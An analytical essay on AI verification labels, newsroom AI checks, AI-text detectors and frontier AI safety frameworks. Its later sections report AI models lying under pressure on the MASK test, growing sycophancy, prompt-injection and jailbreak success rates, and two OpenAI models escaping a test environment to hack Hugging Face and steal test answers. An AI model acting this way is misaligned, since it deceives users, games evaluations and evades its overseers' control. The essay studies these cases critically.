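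Checking a whole encyclopedia article is a much bigger job than checking one post. Suppose an article makes 300 factual claims, 15 of them are false, and the check catches 80% of the false ones. That is a good check, but three errors remain after the 12 it caught are corrected. "12 false claims found and corrected" would be an honest label, while "fact-checked" is likely to leave many readers expecting no errors.

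### What the checks do to beliefs

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the check, reactions to Grok, but not to Perplexity, split along party lines. Grokipedia's label names Grok, so it may well reassure some readers and put others off for reasons unrelated to the article.

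An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 people 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. ChatGPT gave no definite verdict on most of the true headlines and called some false, and participants believed those mislabelled headlines less.

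The model is now very old, so the accuracy figures matter less than the finding that people who saw ChatGPT say it was unsure about a false headline believed the headline more than people who saw no check. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a label without a verdict, since participants learned that an AI had looked at the claim but not whether the claim was true. The result is only suggestive for Grokipedia, because an admission of doubt is a different message from "fact-checked", but one would expect "fact-checked" to raise belief by more.

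Readers also draw conclusions from the absence of a warning. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the "implied truth effect". In their first experiment, with 5,271 participants, warnings on some false headlines made people slightly less likely to believe those headlines but more likely to believe the false ones that had no warning. The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had warnings, they chose 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had warnings, they chose 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings.

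This can be a reasonable inference. If a fact-checker flags false stories, a story it has checked but not flagged is somewhat more likely to be true. But readers can't tell which unflagged stories have been checked. In the second experiment, the researchers tested a remedy by also marking some true headlines as true, so that a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. Sharing of the unmarked false headlines then dropped to 26.9%, slightly below the level when no headlines were marked.

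Grokipedia's label probably makes the ambiguity worse. It covers the entire article without showing which sentences Grok confirmed, couldn't confirm or didn't test, so the natural reading is that they all passed. Marking individual claims as confirmed, unconfirmed or untested would apply the remedy that worked for headlines, but it would make the page look much less flattering.

### An AI check that reports its results

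Mike Caulfield, a researcher who teaches people to verify what they see online, has built an AI fact-checker that works this way. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running it overnight on 82 photos from X, after tuning it on a couple of hundred others. It was finishing the last of the 82 the next morning.

One photo supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed copies of the game's Xbox edition on the shelf behind them, which didn't reach North American shops until June 2005. In another photo, the wrestler John Cena appeared to be wearing a red floral dress in public. The agent traced it to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which Cena wears a checked miniskirt, by matching the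 paper in his hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall in the two images.

Unlike Grokipedia's label, each of these reports states the claim, gives a verdict and links to the evidence, so a sceptical reader can open the original photograph and look at the skirt. The reports also include what remains uncertain. A third photo showed President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, and a hidden watermark revealed that somebody had used AI to make or edit it. The report adds that the watermark does not show which part of the photo was made or edited with AI, and that Kennedy did wear a brace.

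Caulfield picked the examples and gives no error rate for the 82, so they don't show how often the agent is right. Caulfield also writes that the output "requires human validation", but the output includes the evidence, which makes validation possible and much faster than doing the research from scratch. Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely automated process. That may be too soon, but the examples make a strong case that an AI can do this work, and that Grokipedia's label is uninformative because of what xAI chose to display.

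### Objection's Honor Index

A badge can be unfair even when the verdict behind it is published, as a company called Objection showed in 2026. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, was behind the lawsuit that destroyed the news site Gawker. The billionaire Peter Thiel paid for that lawsuit and also backed Objection. According to The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, anyone could pay between $2,500 and $5,000 to dispute a published claim. Investigators gathered evidence and invited the journalist to reply, and then a proprietary AI system judged the claim. An "Honor Index" rated each journalist's credibility.

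D'Souza argues that almost anyone can publish an allegation but very few can afford to challenge one in court. Scientists submit to peer review, he says, and he asks why journalists shouldn't also face outside scrutiny and publish the material behind their stories. Anonymous sources bother him most. He calls them one of the greatest "power asymmetries" in the modern world. As for the AI judge, he cites a study by two University of Chicago legal scholars in which an AI followed precedent in 99% of decisions and human judges did so in 61%.

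The first point is good, since a libel suit costs far more than $5,000. The study is weaker support than it looks. It rejects the idea that the AI was simply the better judge, because the AI decided cases the way law students do, whereas real judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome.

The Intercept makes a more basic criticism of how Objection weighed evidence. Objection gave the most weight to documents and other primary sources, and the least to anonymous sources without a traceable origin. A reporter whose story depended on a whistleblower inside a powerful company would therefore start at a disadvantage, even if the story was true. Objection kept its own investigators anonymous while a case was open. D'Souza defended this by saying that somebody rich might try to bribe them, which is close to the reason reporters give for protecting their sources.

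The fee distorts the index in another way. Objection checked claims that somebody would pay thousands of dollars to dispute, and those are more likely to be about companies and wealthy people than tenants or warehouse workers. A careless reporter who only wrote about the poor might never face a case. Judging by the headline experiments, readers could take the absence of cases to mean that the reporter's work had been checked and found accurate.

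The Intercept reports that both sides would have to agree to the arbitration, but a journalist's name could appear on the site well before a verdict. Objection listed "The Public v. Hannah Broughton" as an active case over a report in the British newspaper *The Mirror* that Amazon employees had to work around a dead colleague. Broughton had repeated the claim from another outlet, *The Western Edge*, and credited it. The case file included other publications' versions of the story but not the original. Such a listing could damage a reporter's reputation in the meantime, whether or not the reporter replied.

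Objection took the site down in late May 2026, about a month after its launch. D'Souza told The Intercept that customers had been asking for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them.

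## Newsroom tests that failed or could be overridden

*The Washington Post* released an AI podcast in December 2025 after most of its scripts had failed the company's own tests. For each listener of "Your Personal Podcast" in the newspaper's mobile app, software picks about four stories, and two synthetic hosts discuss each for up to two minutes. Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within 48 hours of the launch, people at the Post had noticed invented quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong speaker, and a source's words presented as the paper's own position.

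### Three rounds of failing scripts

The newsroom's human testers gave each AI-written script a pass or a fail, which they took to mean publishable or not. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing.

Those figures probably overstate the number of serious errors. According to the Post's internal review, the pass/fail format was meant to produce the most comprehensive list of issues, and testers were told to fail any doubtful script "as a precaution". Some scripts may have failed over a phrase that an editor could fix in seconds. But even if half the failures at the 68% rate were precautionary, 34% of scripts would still have had a real problem. If each script covered one story and the problems fell at random, 81% of four-story episodes would contain at least one bad script.

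The review also found that "further small prompt changes are unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product review team recommended the release anyway, saying it would "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and label the tool as a work in progress that could make mistakes.

The recommendation doesn't strictly contradict the finding, because a better model or an editor who reads every script is more than a small prompt change. But Tani's account mentions no specific repair and no failure rate that would have stopped the launch, so although each script had a threshold, the product as a whole apparently had none. The test seems to have worked well for finding faults, but it was only advisory and could not block the release.

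The podcast also had an automated check, the one the Post described in public. Bailey Kattleman, the head of product and design, told NPR that one language model turns an article into a short script and a second model vets the script for accuracy (Chappell, 2025, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI to create*). It isn't clear whether the scripts in the internal tests had been through the second model. If they had, people rejected more than two-thirds of the scripts it let through. If they hadn't, perhaps because the Post added the second model later, the failure rates are for a different product from the one it released. Either way, invented quotes reached the app after launch, so the second model missed some of the errors that matter most to a newspaper.

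Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners* mentions another measure, an "internal scoring algorithm" that covered factual accuracy, attribution, the tone of the AI voices and how engaging the podcast was. The article gives no scores. If the Post combined the four into a single number, a high score for engagement could offset a low score for accuracy.

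### A beta label instead of a pass

The Post defended the podcast as a beta, an unfinished version released to learn from users. A spokesperson said that digital products get a full launch only "if they prove to be successful for the customer". TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the Post planned to keep publishing the episodes.

This argument has some merit, since some faults appear only when real people use a product, and the Post told listeners that the podcast was experimental. That was more candid than "Fact-checked by Grok". A senior product manager at a rival news organisation also told Tani that personalisation is among the features users most often request.

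But unlike a pass, a warning that appears on every episode can only lower listeners' trust in the whole product, and they need some idea of how far to lower it. "Could contain errors" would be true even if the podcast made only one error a month. "At least 68% of scripts failed our tests" would have been a useful warning, but the product team didn't propose it.

The app also advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material. To do so, a listener would have to open about four articles and compare them with a four-to-eight-minute podcast. That would take at least as much effort as reading the articles, which defeats the purpose of a product for people on the move.

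The beta was also poorly set up to detect the problem. Kattleman told Digiday that the team would judge success by measures such as how often listeners came back and how much they engaged. Listeners who don't notice an invented quote won't stop listening because of it, so the podcast could do well on these measures without becoming more accurate.

The union representing the Post's journalists raised a related objection. It asked why the paper, which corrects errors in its stories, would support technology held to "a different, lower standard". Corrections are also awkward for a personalised product, because people who have already heard a faulty episode may never play it again, whereas a note on an article reaches everyone who opens it later.

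The podcast's later status is unclear. *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026), a short product listing from June, still describes it as available. The listing relies on the Post's help page and Digiday's launch article, so it is weak evidence that the podcast was still available then. The Post doesn't seem to have announced a withdrawal or published any new test results.

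### When the reporter does the checking

Several Norwegian newsrooms use AI for narrower tasks and have a person check the output. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the system at VG, the country's largest newspaper. A model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, then the journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

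In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. This automated check can therefore reject an attempt, though the rate doesn't establish whether it rejected the right ones. Chappell's description of the Post's second model includes no comparable figure.

The regional daily *Bergens Tidende* is a closer comparison, because its AI writes text for readers. It produces a short version of each finished story, which the story's reporter has to check before an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and the editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. Vold guesses that one in ten of the AI's versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point, and "almost never"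 for something the AI made up.

These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner discloses that *Bergens Tidende* and VG's owner, Schibsted Media, help fund the research centre he runs. Someone at Schibsted gave Trattner a less positive account, saying that hallucinations (statements that an AI makes up) are "surprisingly common" in AI output generally. Trattner suggests that both accounts could be right, because summarising a finished text may produce fewer errors and a reporter who knows the story may catch the remaining ones faster.

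The second reason applies directly to the Post. A reporter can recognise an invented quote immediately because they know whom they interviewed, while a listener would have to look it up. At the top of Vold's range, the two checks take about four minutes per story, or 80 minutes a day for a paper that publishes 20 of its own stories daily. The Post couldn't have had an editor listen to every personalised episode, but it built the episodes from scripts of individual stories. It might have asked each reporter to approve a script once, before the software used it in thousands of episodes. Different hosts and formats would have multiplied the number of scripts, so the checks could have taken much longer than in Bergen, but they would still have been done by the people best able to do them.

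### Promises that a person will check

Human checks also fail. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that when *The Daily Beast* tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word news summaries, an error got through despite guardrails. One error is little evidence of how often such summaries go wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that short texts are safe.

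*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of incidents, includes several in which a newsroom's own rules called for a check. *The New York Times* attributed a quote to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI's summary of his views. In a correction more than two weeks later, the newspaper conceded that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* requires a journalist to process whatever an AI tool produces, yet it published a passage with fabricated quotes and sources. Cleveland.com published an article under the byline of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it. The site now credits the article to a desk whose profile says that staff review and edit its AI-assisted work.

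A list of scandals can't show how common they are, because nobody compiles the articles that an editor checked properly. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with a broader sample of 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated.

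The researchers then examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only five articles disclosed any use of AI. Of the 100 newspapers, 91 had no public policy on AI, two banned it, and seven allowed it but required staff to verify AI-generated material. Russell and colleagues write that it is "uncertain whether these checks are consistently carried out".

Two of the seven articles omitted the disclosure their newspaper's policy required, which is reason to doubt that the facts were checked, but not proof that they weren't. Disclosure is the part of these policies that outsiders can see, and a newsroom that neglects it may well neglect the part they can't. But seven articles is a tiny sample, and a reporter could verify every fact and still forget the disclosure. An error the researchers found elsewhere is stronger evidence. *The Advocate-Messenger* published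 an article on its own history that Pangram flagged as AI-generated. The article said the paper prints five days a week, but it prints twice a week, and anyone on the staff could have caught the mistake.

These findings depend on the accuracy of Pangram's detector. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the study, and the detector's reported false-positive rate of 0.001% comes from the company. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about two articles in the whole collection. When the researchers ran 500 of the flagged articles through a competing detector, GPTZero, its results matched Pangram's for 78.4% of them. They attribute the disagreements mainly to articles that mix human and AI writing, which the two programs treat differently.

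### Made by Humans, step by step

In September 2026 *Press Gazette*, a trade publication about the news industry, launched Made by Humans, a tool that uses this kind of detection to check articles before publication and provide a badge afterwards. Its editor-in-chief, Dominic Ponsford, came up with the idea after the publication exposed a series of invented experts and freelancers. Ponsford (2026) writes in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* that the tool runs inside a publisher's content management system, the software in which editors prepare articles.

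Press Gazette's newsroom tool uses Pangram to check text and identifAI to check images, video and audio. It labels each item "AI Generated", "AI Assisted" or "Human Made". If it finds signs of AI, the editor sees a warning and can either go ahead or pause, according to AOP's *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026). Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet* that by November the editor had to review the material before overriding the warning. The system records which checks took place, and an article that passes can carry a badge linked to an authenticity certificate. Articles whose publishers disclose that AI helped have a different badge.

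This is much better than a silent warning. If the record names the editor who overrides, the check is binding in the sense used here. The editor can also ask the writer for notes or earlier drafts, which can provide information the detector doesn't have. But "review" could mean an hour of questions or a glance at the screen, and neither account specifies a minimum.

AOP reports that the European Union's AI Act now requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a human has closely reviewed it. A log of reviews could also help publishers defend leaving the label off, so they have a reason to record reviews whether or not the reviews are careful.

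According to Abu-Fadel, articles that "pass the checks" can carry the "human-made" badge, but this leaves open whether an article passes if an editor dismisses a warning. The answer matters to readers. If editors overrode half of a perfect detector's warnings at random and those articles still got the badge, a human-written article would be only twice as likely to carry it as an AI-written one.

### How good the detectors are

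Neither account gives error rates for the combined tool. AOP repeats the suppliers' own figures. Pangram reports one false positive in 10,000 for its latest version, Pangram 4, and identifAI reports detecting 99.8% of AI-generated images and 91.8% of synthetic voices.

In an independent test, the research organisation Epoch AI ran an earlier version of Pangram, available in June 2026, on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged none of them, and it detected all 297 passages that current AI models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five samples, Pangram missed 10% of the passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones.

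Pangram makes far more errors when someone sets out to fool it. Alexios Mantzarlis, one of the two researchers who analysed Grokipedia's sources, found that rhyme, repetition and archaic language made it less accurate, according to the Reuters Institute at Oxford. He then built a set of 588 AI texts around those weaknesses, and Pangram classified 86% of them as human. This is a worst case, because news stories rarely use rhyme.

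Since human writing almost always passes, the badge's likelihood ratio is roughly one divided by the share of AI texts that also pass. Without overrides, the ratio is about 10 for Epoch AI's imitations and 1.2 for Mantzarlis's set. For text from a simple prompt, it is too high to measure with a sample of this size. The tool should therefore be very good at stopping a freelancer who pastes in a chatbot's answer, and much less reliable against one who has studied the detector. Mantzarlis considers Pangram "pretty solid" for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-written, but is "extremely worried" about verdicts on individual texts, where a writer can lose their job over a false alarm. Made by Humans gives verdicts on individual texts, which is a good reason to let editors override them.

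### Who certified the certifier

*Press Gazette* owns half of Made by Humans, a joint venture with the software company Flip-Pay. It was the first publication to try the tool, and in November it announced that it was believed to be the first news outlet "independently verified" as human-made. The check is only partly independent. Outside companies supply the detectors, but *Press Gazette* helped design the check, its editors decide what to do about warnings, and it profits if other publishers want the badge. According to Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI drafted and a person edited, the announcement describes no separate outside audit.

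A rival called ProudlyHuman gives applicants less influence over the verdict. The Reuters Institute reports that writers submit their work and declare that they used no more than minimal AI. Several detectors then produce a combined score, and a human reviewer examines unclear cases. A work that scores above the threshold for AI gets no certificate, although the writer can appeal. ProudlyHuman also compares the published version with the one it tested, to detect changes made after the check. It still charges applicants and tells them only the decision, so it still faces the incentives that made TRUSTe's seal so uninformative.

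*Press Gazette* supports its case for the badge with an August 2026 survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists. About 95% thought publishers should flag AI-generated content to readers, and 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised use of AI. The 64% figure is good evidence of demand for a detector, since respondents know their own newsrooms. The survey also found that 87% expected some "human-made" guarantee to increase readers' trust, but this is the industry's forecast about its audience, and readers may care less than editors expect. In a six-country survey cited by the Reuters Institute, one third of respondents said they were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article.

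## Safety thresholds for AI models and who decides what counts as a pass

*Press Gazette* helped design the check behind its "human-made" badge and then passed it. The companies that build the most capable AI models have even more control over their own checks. Each writes its own safety policy, known as a safety framework, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. The framework is supposed to limit the company's discretion by setting in advance which test results require which safeguards.

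### How a threshold should work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers several kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, including cybersecurity. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has safeguards in place. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes the next level, "Critical", as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

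Nobody can directly measure whether a model "removes the bottlenecks," so OpenAI uses three tests as warning signs. The model must solve hacking puzzles, exploit real flaws in web applications, and carry out long attacks on a simulated network. Higher scores indicate more risk, and a model that reaches the threshold on all three may need more protection.

Setting the threshold before the test matters because a developer with a finished model, a launch date and competitors can easily find reasons why a worrying result doesn't count. People who set the threshold earlier don't yet know whether it will restrict them. But a developer can weaken its commitment to a threshold without faking any tests. It can choose one that hardly any model would exceed, interpret the rule narrowly once a model has triggered it, or never set a threshold.

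### xAI's limit on lying

xAI (2025) set an unusually clear limit in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It would accept a model for deployment if the model's dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether AI models lie under pressure.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains how the test works. MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer. Then the tester asks about the same fact in a separate conversation, to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. Suppose a model playing a company's press officer denies that a product was recalled, but says in the other conversation that it was. That counts as a lie. If the model wrongly believes there was no recall, it gives the same answer both times, and MASK counts this as a mistake instead.

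The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so questions on which it has no consistent belief lower the rate. If a model had no consistent belief on 200 of 1,000 questions and lied on 480, its rate would be 48% and it would pass, even though it lied on 60% of the questions where it had a consistent belief.

There are some reasons for a lenient limit. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure, so a rate of 49% doesn't mean that half of a model's everyday answers are lies. xAI also considered the link between dishonesty and losing control of an AI hypothetical. The same framework allowed models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, where the danger is more direct. Still, xAI stated the MASK limit in a single sentence and didn't explain why it chose one half.

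Grok 4 scored 43% with an instruction to be honest in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Its model card and the framework are both dated 20 August 2025, so the dates don't show whether xAI chose the limit before it knew the score.

In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a lying rate of 49% for the version that reasons before it answers and 46% for the version that doesn't. The new model lied more often than the old one but still passed, because both rates were below the 50% limit. If the test questions are a random sample of the situations xAI cares about, there is roughly a one in four chance that the reasoning version's true rate was at least 50%. A stricter rule would have included a margin for this uncertainty. Grok 4.1 also became more sycophantic, giving in more often to users' wrong suggestions. That rate rose from 7% to 19% in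 one version and 23% in the other, but xAI had set no limit on sycophancy.

### What happened to the rule

xAI (2025) kept the limit in the next revision, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of 30 December, but also wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might sometimes outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills released only to trusted defenders. The exception is sensible, but the passage doesn't require a named person to approve its use or anyone to record it. A model that failed MASK might therefore have been released with no recorded override for outsiders to find.

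By April 2026, the test had changed. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and called the model significantly more honest than Grok 4. It listed Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same figure as in the 2025 card. Either the modification made no difference to Grok 4's rounded score, or xAI compared results from two different tests. xAI reported no MASK score for the mode in which several copies of Grok 4.20 work together, because the test interferes with the copies' instructions. The December rule still formally applied, but that mode had no score to compare with it.

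xAI (2026) dropped the rule on 30 June, when it replaced the framework with a version that doesn't mention MASK and contains no numerical limit for any test. xAI now compares each risk with "risk tiers" that the document doesn't spell out, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on MASK-Rectified, a test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a rate of 1.90%.

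| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | MASK | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | MASK | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | Modified MASK | 27%; no score for several copies together | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | None |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% | None |

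The new grading is defensible, since an actor who plays a liar isn't lying and a test shouldn't count it as lying. But a drop from 49% to 0.67% could come from a more honest model, an easier test or both, and the published figures don't show which. xAI could have settled this by running Grok 4.1 on the new test or Grok 4.5 on the old one and publishing the result.

Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, xAI corrected several results, including the MASK figure, without giving the earlier MASK number or the reason for the change. xAI had handled an earlier error better, explaining in the Grok 4.1 card that its previous tests of harmful requests had used only the English prompts and warning readers not to compare the old results with the new ones.

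xAI also wrote that Grok 4.6 was below its framework's safety thresholds for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The card cites the June framework as the place where those thresholds are defined. Since that document contains no numbers, a reader who looks them up can't tell how close the model came.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A strict threshold is also of little use if the developer and its critics disagree about what crossing it requires. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of skipping some of the safeguards this rating required.

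The missing safeguards were for misalignment. They protect against a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research, rather than against human attackers who misuse the model. They matter even before a public release, because employees use new models inside the company, where a model with good hacking skills could do a lot of damage.

According to the Midas Project, the framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already addressed this in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that the safeguards were necessary "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities", meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred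 "in conjunction with" such autonomy, and it saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to require them.

This policy is reasonable because a model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after an hour is less likely to escape or carry out a long sabotage campaign. But OpenAI couldn't measure the condition it relied on. It admitted in the same card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was using substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also relied on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

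Some of OpenAI's own evidence weighed against the conclusion that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI described the model's performance on the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's AI testing centre had watched it make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. Neither finding proves that the model could have carried out a campaign against its developer, but both make the conclusion less certain.

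OpenAI also can't easily argue that it had met the stricter requirement anyway. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. The outcome therefore depended on which interpretation was right, and OpenAI chose the interpretation.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Even if he is wrong, OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, in the document that accompanied the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have revised the framework first. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have written it more clearly.

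The dispute has had no known official outcome. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke out of a test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. That is a good question about the newer models, but the incident doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

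Critics also asked whether the hack meant that a model had reached Critical. Johnston thought so on a plain reading, but noted that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear whether the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about the rating and promised a technical report.

### Limits that nobody has set

Both disputes concern written rules, but developers have left many other limits undefined. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and every developer scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances.

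A risk tolerance is the amount of harm a company is prepared to accept, such as no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It differs from a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, such as automate cyberattacks. A company needs something like a risk tolerance to decide how good its safeguards must be. If a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 500 chance per year of an attack that deadly, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk by at least 95% to meet the tolerance above. Without a tolerance, the company can call almost any level of protection sufficient.

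A company that releases a model has decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, whether or not it publishes a number for that risk, and leaving the number out mainly makes the decision harder to criticise. Nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, and a precise number could make a guess look like a measurement, which is a good reason to publish a range and a safety margin. Stelling and colleagues graded written policies, and a careful company can have a vague policy, so a low score doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous.

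xAI's results show what can happen to a measurement without a limit. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions, for example in an email, can divert a model from its task. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. On AgentHarm, which asks models to carry out crimes such as fraud, the rate of violations rose from 14% to 30%. The settings may have differed somewhat, but xAI had no published threshold for either test. It wrote that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models.

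xAI had planned to do more. In both August and December 2025, it wrote that it would add thresholds for other benchmarks. The June 2026 framework removed the two it had.

### When a result did change the decision

Developers have sometimes lost time, money and customers' goodwill because of safety thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could do this, but it still introduced the stronger protections its framework required, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous conversations about weapons.

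OpenAI has also acted on doubtful results. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company warned in June 2025 that coming models might increase the risk of biological weapons, and it rated ChatGPT Agent as High the next month. By December it was planning as though every new model might be High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex is a good example of such caution, regardless of the dispute over misalignment. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough to count as High capability. On OpenAI's consistency test, the older model succeeded 87% of the time and the new one 90%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. The new model also completed 80% of the scenarios on simulated networks, up from 53%. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the new model had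 High capability, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. xAI had treated a similarly narrow margin for Grok 4.1 as a pass.

Those safeguards would inconvenience some honest users. One program looked for conversations about cybersecurity, and a second decided which of them were dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the model's responses that the second program flagged were dangerous. OpenAI also sent some risky requests to a weaker model and asked people who often used advanced hacking features to verify their identity.

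It is less clear how good the safeguards had to be. OpenAI asked testers to defeat the second program, and they found six universal jailbreaks, methods that work on a whole set of forbidden requests. OpenAI judged these "not blocking" and said it would fix them. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests with up to 200 tries at each.

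OpenAI argued that it could go ahead because the program was only one layer of protection, and someone who got past it could still lose their account. The threshold required OpenAI to add protections but let the company decide when they were good enough. Its own Safety Advisory Group decided that the remaining risk was low enough, and OpenAI doesn't explain how many jailbreaks would have been too many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for such safeguards.

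The strongest case came in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed over the next days and in the weeks since the Hugging Face hack:

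- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.
- It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.
- It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company wouldn't accept that increase, or delay its largest training run, just to make its documents look better. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company's first model at that level.

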